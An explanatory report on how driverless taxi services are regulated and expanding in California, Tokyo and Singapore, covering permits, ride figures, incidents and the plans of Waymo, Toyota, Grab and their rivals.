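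Public reporting fails when the useful data stays secret. Waymo's latest California filing covers 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, but the public version omits the number of trips in each tract, as Hubbard notes, so planners can't tell from it whether the cars serve poorer districts.

### Who decides in California

American law traditionally makes the federal government responsible for vehicle safety, states for driving licences and cities for the use of streets. A robotaxi is both vehicle and driver, so it doesn't fit neatly into this division. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission decide where robotaxis may run. The commission regulates ride-hailing firms but not ordinary taxis, so cities can license a taxi fleet but have no say over a driverless one, according to Government Technology.

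Cities tried to change this in 2024, when the League of California Cities, which represents them, backed a state bill, SB 915, to let them regulate driverless cars like taxis. In the year before, the cars had blocked emergency vehicles and interfered with firefighting (Hendershot and Conklin, 2024, *Cal Cities-sponsored bill puts local officials in the driver's seat*). Companies would have needed a local permit, but cities could not have banned them outright. Opponents said the bill would create too much red tape for the industry, and it was dropped the same year. The Robot Report wrote at the time that San Francisco had also sued the commission to cut the number of robotaxis on its streets.

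In August 2026 the commission let Waymo expand further, across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). A month later San Diego's council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, 2026, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*).

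The cities got a narrower law, SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1246*). From July 2028 companies must send technicians to a crash or a stalled car at once, and warn local authorities when a whole fleet fails. City attorneys may sue for civil penalties. The League had supported the bill because companies had no duty to send anyone to the scene (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). The law gives cities no power to refuse a service, and its stated aim is for expansion to happen "under the supervision of this state".

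An earlier version of the law would have required one remote worker for every three cars, or 1,000 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000. Waymo had about 70 on duty for a fleet that size in February. The final law instead requires enough staff to answer every call immediately. It excuses companies when the phone network fails for reasons outside their control, which is a risk in a citywide power cut.

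Another gap concerns planned events. California lets emergency officials order a company to clear an area, and the company must instruct its fleet within two minutes. But the law defines an emergency as "sudden" and "unexpected", which fits a blackout better than a planned event such as Fourth of July fireworks.

One practical argument for state control is that a trip across the Bay Area can pass through several cities, and a small one that refused a permit could cut the route to an airport. The state can also act firmly, as it did with November's freeway ban, for which the Department of Motor Vehicles cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Within days, San Diego's transport officials again asked for local control, pointing to the freeway ban and to an incident at a trolley station, where the ban does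 not apply (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

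## How robotaxis grew in the San Francisco Bay Area

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run self-driving cars on public roads and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. Waymo received permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco almost five years after getting its first permit for driverless testing. Three years later, it had permission to offer paid rides in 18 counties.

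### The two permits

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, for testing without one, and for deployment, which allows a company to offer a regular service. An applicant for deployment must say where and in what conditions its cars are designed to drive. According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV grants the permit only if it concludes that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. A company must get the DMV's approval again before it sends cars beyond the approved area.

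The CPUC runs pilot programmes, in which a company may carry passengers but not charge them, and deployment programmes, in which it may charge. Each type has a version with a safety operator and one without, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. A company needs the matching DMV permit before joining any of them.

For driverless rides, the company must also submit a passenger safety plan that covers how riders find the right car, how they reach staff during a trip, what happens if someone outside the car is hostile, and how all this works for disabled passengers. Waymo's plan requires California account holders to be at least 18, so the company does not offer Bay Area riders the teen accounts it has in Phoenix and Nashville. In a January 2026 filing, Waymo (2026) asked the CPUC to lift the commission's ban on unaccompanied minors.

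The DMV can suspend a testing or deployment permit, or restrict where the company may use it. The freeway ban of November 2026 restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A company that loses its DMV deployment permit can't carry paying passengers, because the CPUC requires that permit. The CPUC can suspend only the passenger service. The company could still test its cars after a CPUC suspension, because the DMV controls access to the roads.

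The CPUC also uses the word "suspension" when its staff need more time to review a company's application, which it calls an advice letter. The agency notes that suspending a letter does not affect the company's existing service.

Under new DMV rules, police can also take the less drastic step of citing driverless cars for traffic violations (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026).

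### From testing to fares, 2018 to 2023

In October 2018 Waymo became the first company with a California permit to test on public roads without anyone at the wheel (Hawkins, 2018, *Waymo gets the green light to test fully driverless cars in California*). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had opened its pilot programmes for autonomous vehicles that May. Zoox, now Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary, was the only company to file a report for the first few months. By the summer of 2021, eight companies, including Pony.ai, were reporting, according to the lists in CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*.

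None of them could charge a fare under the pilot rules. The CPUC created the paid programmes in November 2020 and issued the first permits on 28 February 2022, allowing Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for rides with a safety operator aboard (CPUC, 2022).

Cruise got permission to charge for driverless rides before Waymo did. It applied in November 2021, and on 2 June 2022 the CPUC approved the application for late-night service in part of San Francisco. Waymo applied in December 2022. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC approved Waymo's application and let Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. By October Waymo was expanding its San Francisco service area to 47 square miles (Hawkins, 2023), nearly the whole city.

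### Cruise's crash

Cruise's wider service lasted less than three months. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still ran over the pedestrian, then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits on 24 October, saying the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in other cities, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists Cruise's three passenger permits as suspended.

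Waymo was then the only company in California with a paid driverless service. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that driverless taxis carried passengers less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024. By September 2025 the figure was nearly five million, and Waymo accounted for all the growth since Cruise's exit.

### Down the Peninsula, onto the freeway and into the airports

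Waymo expanded through a series of approvals. The table lists the dates, taken from the CPUC's 2026 decision. For each later expansion, Waymo got the DMV's approval and then submitted a revised safety plan to the CPUC.

| Area added | DMV approval | Application to the CPUC | CPUC approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the application | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
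| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

Opponents asked the commissioners to review the March 2024 approval, which CPUC staff had granted. The commissioners upheld it on 20 June 2024. Waymo dropped its San Francisco waitlist later that month.

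The CPUC approved Waymo's service in San José in May 2025, but Waymo did not offer trips between San Francisco and San José until November. It announced the first freeway rides, for selected passengers, on the same day. The new network covered 260 square miles, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix* (2025), more than five times the San Francisco service area of two years earlier. One possible trip ran 45 miles down U.S. 101, from near San Francisco City Hall to San José's airport, as Police1 reported.

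Robotaxi companies negotiate with each airport separately, because each airport authority issues its own permits and sets its own terms. Waymo began serving San José's airport with the November expansion and started carrying passengers to and from San Francisco International in January 2026, according to Electrek (2026).

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into Bay Area freeway lanes where construction was under way. The company's safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo gradually resumed freeway trips from the end of July, but the DMV banned them on 11 November, almost exactly a year after the company had announced them.

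### The approval of August 2026

The CPUC took more than six months to review the latest expansion, far longer than the two before it. During the review, Waymo couldn't start service in the new areas. It also couldn't charge California passengers for rides in its new car, the Ojai, which began picking up riders in June, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026).

The CPUC received 29 letters supporting Waymo's application, from groups including blind people's organisations, chambers of commerce, cyclists' groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. San Diego's transit agency and its taxi advisory committee protested, arguing that stalled cars could block trolley tracks, that robotaxis would harm taxi drivers, and that local governments should have a say. Staff rejected the protests because the rules for this kind of application do not allow objections to policies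 the commission has already settled. Staff had to check whether Waymo's safety plan met the requirements. On 1 May they asked for more detail on unaccompanied children and on what happens to riders when the service breaks down, and in August they approved the plan.

The approval covers roughly 40,000 square miles where 25 million people live, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026). A Bloomberg table from the start of September, reproduced in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), lists Waymo's service area as more than 330 square miles in the Bay Area, more than 120 in Los Angeles and 50 in San Diego. Together they make up a little over 1% of the approved area, although Waymo added more territory in October. The number of census tracts in Waymo's filings more than tripled over the summer, which Hubbard reads as "a statement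 of intent more than a measure of growth".

### How many rides and cars are in the Bay Area?

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, and 4.08 million in the third quarter. These are the most reliable figures available because Waymo has to report them to the CPUC, but they cover the whole state, including Los Angeles and, from September, San Diego. The public data omits trips per census tract, so only Waymo and the CPUC can calculate the Bay Area's share.

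Some accounts give California's total as the Bay Area's. Herger gives 1.4 million rides a month for the Bay Area alone, close to the 1.37 million that Road to Autonomy gives for the whole state in June. Herger's figure would also mean about 39 rides a day for each of 1,200 cars, and almost no rides in Los Angeles.

Waymo told Gazetteer SF (2026) that it had more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area, up from more than 800 a year earlier. According to Waymo's January filing, 829 of its cars drove at some point on 20 December 2025 in the part of San Francisco affected by a power cut, so its Bay Area fleet had at least that many cars.

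Bloomberg's table lists more than 900 cars in Los Angeles. If cars in both regions averaged the same number of rides, the Bay Area would account for about 57% of the state's rides, or roughly 870,000 in September (about 29,000 a day). If Bay Area cars were 20% less busy than those in Los Angeles, the monthly figure would be about 790,000, and if they were 25% busier, about 955,000. A reasonable estimate is therefore 800,000 to 950,000 rides a month. This range is approximate because the fleet counts are minimums and the calculation leaves out San Diego's few dozen cars.

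### Slower growth, a summer dip and a record

Waymo's statewide rides roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but not steadily. The table shows average rides per week, with the September 2025 figure calculated from the 50% annual increase that Hubbard reports.

| Period | Rides per week in California |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | about 122,000 |
| September 2025 | about 238,000 |
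| April 2026 | 330,400 |
| June 2026 | about 315,000 |
| July and August 2026 | about 288,000 |
| September 2026 | about 357,000 |

Growth slowed before rides began to fall. Weekly rides rose by 14,800 in January 2026 but by only 2,700 in March, according to Business Insider's *Waymo’s Bumpy Month* (2026). The article links the slowdown to Waymo's decision to put more of its resources into other regions. The researcher Matthew Raifman also thought growth was flattening, but argued that weak demand did not fully explain it.

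The freeway pause is a good explanation for the summer fall in rides, but not for the first-quarter slowdown, because it began only in May. Rides recovered after the freeways started to reopen. The average trip with a passenger also lengthened, from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third. Hubbard points out that freeways were available for only part of the third quarter, so a larger service area and airport trips may also have made trips longer.

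A shortage of cars is a less likely reason for the summer dip, because the fleet kept growing and the cars drove more miles with no ride assigned. The permit delay kept Waymo out of new areas until mid-August, but it would not explain why people in the existing areas took fewer rides.

One strong month is not much evidence of a new trend, and September was only about 8% above April's weekly peak. In August, Road to Autonomy projected more than 2 million paid rides a month in California by early 2027, partly because freeways had reopened to robotaxis, but they have since closed again. The CPUC's next quarterly reports, due on 1 February 2027, should show whether the ban reduced rides statewide.

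### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

Tesla offers rides in the Bay Area with an employee in the driver's seat. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), it uses a charter-party permit, the kind that limousine companies hold, which does not by itself allow autonomous rides, even with someone at the wheel. In March 2026 a CPUC official said that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state. That spring, the number of active cars in its Bay Area service fell from 107 to 9 within weeks, Electrek (2026) reported. Tesla hopes to offer robotaxis, but the "robotaxi" service reported in July to have reached San Francisco's airport was ordinary ride-hailing.

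Zoox carries passengers without a driver in San Francisco, in a vehicle built for that purpose, but the rides are free because the company has only pilot permits. In July 2026 federal regulators allowed it to put up to 2,500 of the vehicles a year into commercial use, and in August it began charging for rides in Las Vegas. It still needs deployment permits from the DMV and the CPUC before it can charge in San Francisco.

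Other companies are further from offering a public service. Nuro, a Silicon Valley developer, got a DMV permit in May 2026 to test driverless cars at up to 45 miles per hour in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties. WeRide may carry passengers around San José in a pilot, but it can't charge them or open the rides to the general public. Companies with testing permits drove a total of just over nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Waymo's California passenger service drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

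Baidu never got beyond testing in the Bay Area. The DMV gave it a permit to test with a safety operator in 2016, and in January 2021 allowed it to test three cars without one in Sunnyvale. Baidu is not among the companies that have reported passenger service to the CPUC since 2018.

### How fast could other cities move?

Launching a robotaxi service took longer in the Bay Area than it would now. California had to write its rules while the companies were still developing their software, and the paid programmes did not exist until two years after Waymo's first driverless permit. Waymo has since launched much faster in other American cities. It took its first public riders in Dallas and Houston in February 2026 and opened both services to everyone in August. In San Diego it had its first riders within three weeks of the CPUC's approval, and anyone could ride from 14 October, according to Waymo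 (2026).

Those periods don't include the mapping and testing that came before them. Waymo also arrived with software it had already used for millions of paid rides. A company without that record would have more to prove. Even Waymo has not yet repeated these openings in a city that drives on the left.

Expanding a robotaxi service also takes much longer than starting one. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area about seven years after its first driverless permit, and reached 1,200 a year later. A city that opens to robotaxis in 2027 may have only a few dozen cars for some time, as San Diego, Denver and Tampa did at their launches.

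A robotaxi service can also lose permits or access it has gained. Cruise lost its California permits three weeks after one crash, and Waymo has lost access to the freeways twice in a year. When Cruise stopped, San Franciscans could still use Waymo, but a city with only one operator would have had no robotaxis.

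## Tokyo's plans for driverless taxis in 2027

Tokyo has no driverless taxi service yet. Waymo has tested its cars there since 2025 with professional taxi drivers aboard, and it plans to carry its first passengers without drivers in 2027. Toyota will build cars for Waymo's robotaxi fleet, and Uber is preparing a rival pilot.

### From test cars to a launch agreement

Waymo announced in December 2024 that it would bring its cars to Tokyo in partnership with the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu and the booking app GO. Waymo's *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (2024) lists learning to drive on the left as one purpose of the trip. Nihon Kotsu's drivers would first operate Jaguar I-PACE cars manually in districts such as Minato and Shinjuku to collect data, according to Asia Business Daily's *Google Waymo Robotaxi Enters Japan... "Great Help for Super-Aged Society*.

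Waymo began testing on public roads in April 2025 in seven of Tokyo's 23 wards: Minato, Shinjuku, Shibuya, Chiyoda, Chuo, Shinagawa and Koto. These wards hold most of the city's main business and nightlife districts. The cars later began to drive themselves, with Nihon Kotsu staff as safety operators. At a Tokyo press briefing in March 2026, Waymo said it was making steady progress in Japan (Waymo, 2026).

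On 14 September 2026 the three firms agreed to prepare a commercial driverless service for 2027. According to Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, the service will run around the clock and grow from an initial fleet of unstated size to about 100 cars in "key Tokyo neighborhoods". The date depends on approval from national and local authorities, and on the firms finishing their checks of the technology and their joint operations. When the firms made the announcement, Nihon Kotsu drivers were still riding in the test cars, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*.

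*Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (青山, 2026) describes how the firms divide the work. Waymo supplies the driving software, its supporting systems and the fleet management. GO designs how the service works for riders and deals with local taxi operators. Nihon Kotsu runs the cars day to day, looks after the depots and helps customers. Waymo therefore depends on a local taxi company for much of the work on the street, such as recovering a stuck car.

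Riders will be able to book through either GO's app or Waymo's. GO's app will show ordinary taxis and Waymo cars together, so the firms need not lose a customer who faces a long wait for a robotaxi. Fares will stay at current levels, according to *自動運転タクシーが2027年いよいよ東京を走る｢Waymo｣日本交通､GOが描く商用化への道* (石井, 2026). Waymo rides in California cost around 30% more than other ride-hailing, so Tokyo riders would get a better deal by comparison, but the service would not make taxis cheaper.

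Hiroshi Nakajima, GO's president, said the partners were "launching as a full commercial service". If they do, Tokyo would skip San Francisco's long stage of free rides for invited people, but the announcement does not rule out a gradual opening.

### Toyota's cars

In a second announcement, on 30 October 2026, Toyota and Waymo said they would begin "initial operations to test and validate" a fleet of Toyota's bZ4X electric cars in Japan in 2027, with Britain and Waymo's other markets to follow in later years (Toyota, 2026). Many news outlets reported more than Toyota had promised, describing a second taxi service. Tuoi Tre News' *Toyota, Waymo to start driverless taxi operations in Japan* (2026), a report from the Jiji Press agency, stated that Toyota would launch Japan's first driverless taxis in 2027.

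In Toyota's Japanese text, *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), the initial operations "include" testing and validation. This wording leaves a little more room for paying passengers but doesn't promise them. The text also describes the bZ4X as the car to be used for Waymo's robotaxis, which connects the two plans. Toyota makes the car, and Waymo provides the driving system and the taxi service.

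Toyota's cars may be among the 100 planned with GO and Nihon Kotsu, so adding the two together could count the same cars twice. Waymo's September post does not mention Toyota or name the car that will open the service. Waymo will most likely start with the Jaguars it has already tested in Tokyo and add the Toyotas once they have passed their own tests. According to News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*, the companies have not decided where the Toyotas will run, so they could also go to another city first.

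The two companies had worked toward this since April 2025, when they signed a preliminary agreement "to explore a collaboration", according to Woven by Toyota's *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward* (2025). Under the new plan, Toyota will assemble the cars and fit Waymo's hardware at its Takaoka plant in central Japan. The cars will have automatic doors and extra legroom in the back. The deal gives Waymo a mass manufacturer of right-hand-drive cars, which it will need if it wants more than a few hundred of them in Japan and Britain. Toyota also plans to start making private cars with its own self-driving system in 2028, so it may become a competitor as well as a supplier.

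### Three approvals

Japan has allowed Level 4 driving on public roads since April 2023, when an amendment to the Road Traffic Act took effect. Trials with a safety operator who can take over need no special permit as long as the car obeys ordinary traffic law, so Waymo could start testing within months of announcing its plan. A driverless taxi service needs three approvals.

| Approval | Who decides | What it covers |
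| --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle | Transport ministry | Whether the system drives safely within stated conditions, such as road type, speed and weather |
| Driverless operation | The prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police | Where and how the cars run, who monitors them, and what happens after a crash |
| Passenger business | Transport ministry | Whether the firm may carry passengers for a fare |

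Nihon Kotsu already has a taxi licence, so the first two approvals are probably the harder ones. The first approval is specific to the vehicle, so a Jaguar's approval would not cover a Toyota. That is another reason to expect the bZ4X to come later.

For the second approval, the commission must consult the heads of the municipalities where the cars will run. Tokyo's ward mayors would therefore have a say, which California's cities lack, but could not veto the approval. The operator must also appoint a supervisor to monitor the cars, on board or remotely, and must send staff to the scene of a crash. California will not have similar requirements until July 2028.

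The government estimated that the permit process took about 11 months for the first Level 4 projects, and in 2024 it set a target of two months. To open by the end of 2027, Waymo and its partners would have to submit complete applications by the end of January if the process took 11 months, but could wait until October if it took two. In September they were still working with ministries to secure the permits and did not say whether they had applied.

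The early projects are a poor guide to how regulators will treat a driverless taxi in Shibuya. The first project to get permission, in the town of Eiheiji in May 2023, ran small electric carts at up to 12 kilometres an hour on about two kilometres of a former railway line. eWeek's *GO’s $553M Japan IPO Puts Robotaxi Operations Ahead of Self-Driving Tech* describes commercial driverless transport in Japan as still "narrow". Regulators have much more to check on open city streets, so they may well take longer than two months.

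### Can a car obey the law in Tokyo traffic?

The motoring critic 国沢 (2026), in *トヨタ×ウェイモの無人タクシーには思わぬ壁がある*, argues that traffic law will hold robotaxis back more than technology will. Almost nobody on Tokyo's urban expressways keeps to the speed limit, and a car that does so attracts tailgaters and slows everyone else. Recent rules make it hard to overtake cyclists legally, and a car that always gives way may never get through a busy pedestrian crossing. After riding in several Japanese test vehicles, the critic concluded that strictly legal driving works only in places like Hachijojima, an island with 7,000 people, or rural areas with very little traffic.

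Waymo's tests count against the strongest version of 国沢's concern. Its cars drove themselves for about a year in central Tokyo, and the company reports that they handle narrow residential streets and dense crowds. But a Nihon Kotsu driver was there to take over, and Waymo's September post has no figure for how often that happened. If the drivers stepped in mainly to get the car through crossings or past parked vans, the problem that worries 国沢 would appear only after they left, when a car might wait safely for ten minutes but block the road behind it.

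国沢 also suggests that a robotaxi's operator might share the blame for some crashes it did not cause, since a robotaxi cannot avoid every crash. In a recent case on a Tokyo expressway, a street racer came fast out of a blind bend and hit the back of a car that was heading for an exit at about 10 kilometres an hour over the speed limit. The police held that the driver in front had a duty of care too. 国沢 accepts that Waymo's cars now cause almost no crashes, and expects the police to adjust speed limits, lane rules and crossings where the cars run. Waymo could also avoid the problem at first by staying off the expressways, as it has to do now in California.

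Heavy rain and snow may also limit the service, according to 国沢. Central Tokyo rarely gets snow, but it does get summer downpours and typhoons, and a fleet that stops in a storm would be unavailable when demand for taxis is highest.

### Uber, Japanese developers and Apollo Go

In March 2026 Uber, the British software developer Wayve and the carmaker Nissan announced a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo for late 2026. eWeek reported that the pilot would use Nissan Leaf electric cars with Wayve's software, that riders would book through Uber's app, and that safety operators would be aboard at the start. Uber may therefore carry passengers in a self-driving car in Tokyo before Waymo does, but its pilot is at an earlier stage, because Waymo intends to open with nobody at the wheel. The pilot also lets Uber enter the market without GO.

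The Japanese company TIER IV, which leads the development of the free, open-source driving software Autoware, agreed in 2025 to build a robotaxi business with the transport start-up newmo. *TIER IV, Newmo made-in-Japan robotaxis* (Payne, 2025) also reports that the government aims to have self-driving vehicles in more than 100 places by 2027. That aim is mainly to keep transport running in the regions, so Japan could meet it with slow buses in small towns and still have few robotaxis in Tokyo.

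Apollo Go is not part of any of these plans and seems to have announced none of its own for Tokyo. Of the places where it has tested, Hong Kong's Airport Island has the driving conditions most like Japan's.

An earlier plan for driverless taxis in Tokyo failed. In October 2023 Honda, General Motors and Cruise said they would start a service in central Tokyo in early 2026 and expand it to 500 cars. Days later California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors ended its funding the following year. Waymo has a far stronger record than Cruise had, but its plan also depends on how it fares in the United States, where regulators have just taken its cars off California's freeways.

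### What 100 cars would add

Japan's taxi companies employed about 290,000 drivers in 2019 and about 230,000 in 2023, and their average age is close to 60. Many left during the pandemic and did not return. The shortage is less severe in Tokyo than in the regions, because fares rose in late 2022 and drivers there earn more. Even so, taxis in cities like Tokyo were often fully booked at the busiest hours as tourism reached record levels, according to Unseen Japan's *Self-Driving Taxis Will Hit Tokyo Streets on a Test Run in 2025*.

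Waymo and Nihon Kotsu both write of "future" driver shortages, and Yasuharu Wakabayashi, Nihon Kotsu's president, expects robotaxis to coexist with taxis that people drive. His company has an interest in saying so while it still needs to recruit drivers, but his expectation also fits an industry where many drivers will retire within ten years.

Unlike American cities, Japan has not filled the gap with private drivers. Since April 2024, people in Tokyo have been allowed to carry paying passengers in their own cars, but only under a taxi company's management and mostly at hours when the transport ministry calculates that there are too few taxis. GO and Uber therefore mainly send licensed taxis. Because Tokyo has no large group of private Uber drivers, robotaxis there would take their passengers from those taxis or from trains.

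Robotaxis' clearest opportunity in Tokyo is at night, because trains stop at around 12:30 or 1 a.m. and start again at about 5 a.m. Waymo's announcement begins with a rider who has missed the last subway. Ordinary taxis charge 20% more between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. If robotaxi fares match taxi fares, riders would presumably pay that surcharge too, even though there is no driver to compensate for working late.

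Waymo's fleet of 100 cars would not change much in Tokyo, which has roughly 40,000 taxis. If each car gave as many rides as Waymo's Bay Area cars seem to, about 24 a day, the fleet would provide about 2,400 rides a day. Tokyo's taxis usually have two drivers who alternate on long shifts, so 100 robotaxis would do the work of about 200 drivers, compared with the 60,000 drivers the industry lost in four years.

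The cars would also be thinly spread. The seven test wards cover about 141 square kilometres, so there would be one car for every 1.4 square kilometres, including those being charged or cleaned. Waymo has about twice as many cars per square kilometre in the Bay Area. The partners will probably have to start in a few districts if they want short waits.

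## Singapore's trials in Punggol and its plans to 2028

Singapore has started with one district, Punggol, an area of mostly public housing in the north-east. Anyone can ride free there in small self-driving shuttles with a safety operator aboard. The shuttles keep to set stops, so they work more like a minibus than a taxi. Grab planned to add paid, on-demand rides before the end of 2026 but does not seem to have begun them by early December. Waymo aims to open a driverless taxi service in Singapore in 2028.

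### From invited riders to free rides

Singapore has tested self-driving vehicles since at least 2013. The opposition MP Louis Chua, in *Speech by Louis Chua on accelerating autonomous vehicle rollout* (2026), listed early trials at the one-north business park with nuTonomy, an MIT spin-off, and later ones on the resort island of Sentosa. In 2025 a 17-member committee chaired by Jeffrey Siow, now the transport minister, began planning a wider rollout. That September WeRide partnered with Grab and Pony.ai partnered with ComfortDelGro, according to Ang's *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Singapore* (2026), and both pairs chose Punggol.

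| Operator and developer | Routes | Limited or invited riders | Free public rides | Paid rides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grab with WeRide | 1 and 3 | From early 2026 | From 1 April 2026 | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| ComfortDelGro with Pony.ai | 2 | From April 2026 | From 22 June 2026 | Not begun |

Grab's two routes run from the Matilda Court housing blocks, one to the Oasis Terraces neighbourhood centre and the other to Punggol Coast Mall. ComfortDelGro's service opened with three stops between the One Punggol community centre and the same mall. The service took hundreds of bookings on its first day, according to Anand's *Punggol's second autonomous shuttle draws hundreds of bookings on launch day* (2026).

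The Land Transport Authority (LTA), which regulates Singapore's roads and public transport, published its first quarterly report on the trials on 4 December 2026. It had approved 30 vehicles, of which 24 carried passengers and the rest delivered goods or cleaned streets. The passenger vehicles gave 35,600 rides in the first nine months of the year. About 23,000 of those rides, or 250 a day, came in the third quarter, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *陆交局发首份自驾车季度报告* (2026).

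The vehicles do not drive far yet. If all 30 ran throughout the third quarter, each covered about 36 kilometres a day, while Waymo's California cars average up to about 280. The trials are also labour-intensive, having created 150 full-time jobs, or five per vehicle, including safety and remote operators.

### Fares, safety operators and a near miss

In July, LTA and Grab announced a trial in which riders could book a direct trip between any two existing stops, after LTA's surveys found that some riders wanted to choose where they got on and off. Selected riders would go first, and Grab would open the service to everyone in the fourth quarter and charge commercial fares, according to AsiaOne's *Grab to pilot direct route services for self-driving shuttles in Punggol* (2026). In September, Grab announced plans to expand its fleet from 10 cars to 50 and to consider areas beyond Punggol, as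 CNA reported in *Grab to expand autonomous vehicle fleet from 10 to 50* (2026).

The rides were still free on 6 November, according to AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (2026), and nothing suggests that Grab has started charging since. An incident on 5 November had made the deadline harder to meet.

On the morning of 5 November, a Grab car testing a new route for the on-demand service turned left on a green light at a crossing on Punggol Field Walk. A girl and a woman also had a green light but had stood at the kerb for about five seconds before the girl stepped out. According to LTA's preliminary account, reported in *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026), the car was already tracking both pedestrians and braked and steered away when the girl moved, and the safety operator then took over and steered clear. In a video of the incident,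 the girl stops as the car passes in front of her and the woman pulls her back.

On that account, the car detected the girl but did not allow for a person standing at a green light starting to walk. Some commenters on the video thought a human driver could have made the same mistake. The company could make the car wait for anyone at the kerb, but the car would then take longer to turn at every busy crossing.

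LTA told Grab to stop testing at such junctions until the investigation finished, and testing was still on hold at some junctions according to a Lianhe Zaobao headline on 4 December. Grab would have to finish testing, open the service to the public and start charging within four weeks to keep to its plan.

The Punggol shuttles still carry an operator, though some news reports call them "driverless". On the morning of the near miss, the operator had to take over.

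A safety operator's intervention can also lead to a crash. On 17 January a ComfortDelGro car on a road test detected an object that was not there and moved into the next lane as a precaution. The safety operator saw no reason for the manoeuvre and took control, and the car hit a road divider. A simulation showed that the car would probably have finished the manoeuvre safely by itself, according to LTA's *Media Statement on Incident at Edgedale Plains* (2026). The car's false detection started the sequence, although a Straits Times headline attributed the collision to "human intervention".

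### What "accident-free" covers

*Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (Wong, 2026) reports "zero accidents" for a period that includes the January collision. LTA's report also describes three incidents in the third quarter and four more by 3 December. Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) reports only that no road incident had caused an injury or death. LTA found that the self-driving vehicles were not at fault in two of the seven incidents. In two others, they broke traffic rules, according to Lim's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (2026).

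Even the narrower claim is weak evidence of safety. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have an injury crash about once every 425,000 kilometres on the American streets where it operates. Singapore's vehicles had covered less than half that distance, so human drivers might well have had no injury crashes either. The vehicles also had people aboard who could take over. Grab's planned larger fleet would produce useful figures much sooner.

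### How the Land Transport Authority approves a vehicle

A vehicle must pass tests off the public road before it can begin trials on real streets. LTA's *Autonomous Vehicles* describes the test circuit, which copies Singapore's road layouts, signs and traffic rules. Neolix, a Chinese maker of delivery vehicles, recently reached the street-trial stage.

The tests then get harder in steps. Slides from a 2020 workshop of SIP-adus, a Japanese government research programme on automated driving, set out three "milestone" tests for Singapore. The first covered a small, limited test area, the second covered a denser and more complex one, and only the third dealt with taking the safety operator out of the vehicle. In 2026 the Ministry of Transport also had a two-stage "deployment readiness assessment" for vehicles that companies want to use commercially, which was the subject of a parliamentary question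 (*LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making*, 2026).

Companies also follow a national standard, Technical Reference 68, which LTA announced in *Singapore Develops Provisional National Standards to Guide Development of Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). It covers how the vehicle should behave on the road and handle faults, how to protect it from hackers, and what data it should record.

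All the current trials take place in what LTA calls a sandbox, which lets it approve tests while the permanent law is unfinished. The government aims to introduce a bill in 2027 on the use of self-driving vehicles, according to Berita Harian's *Kenderaan Berautonomi* (2026). Waymo's service would therefore probably open under rules that Parliament has not yet seen.

In Singapore, the Land Transport Authority (LTA) makes most of these decisions, while Japan divides them between a ministry and the police, and California between two state agencies. After the girl stepped out in Punggol, LTA could restrict Grab's testing within about a day and apply the order only to one kind of junction.

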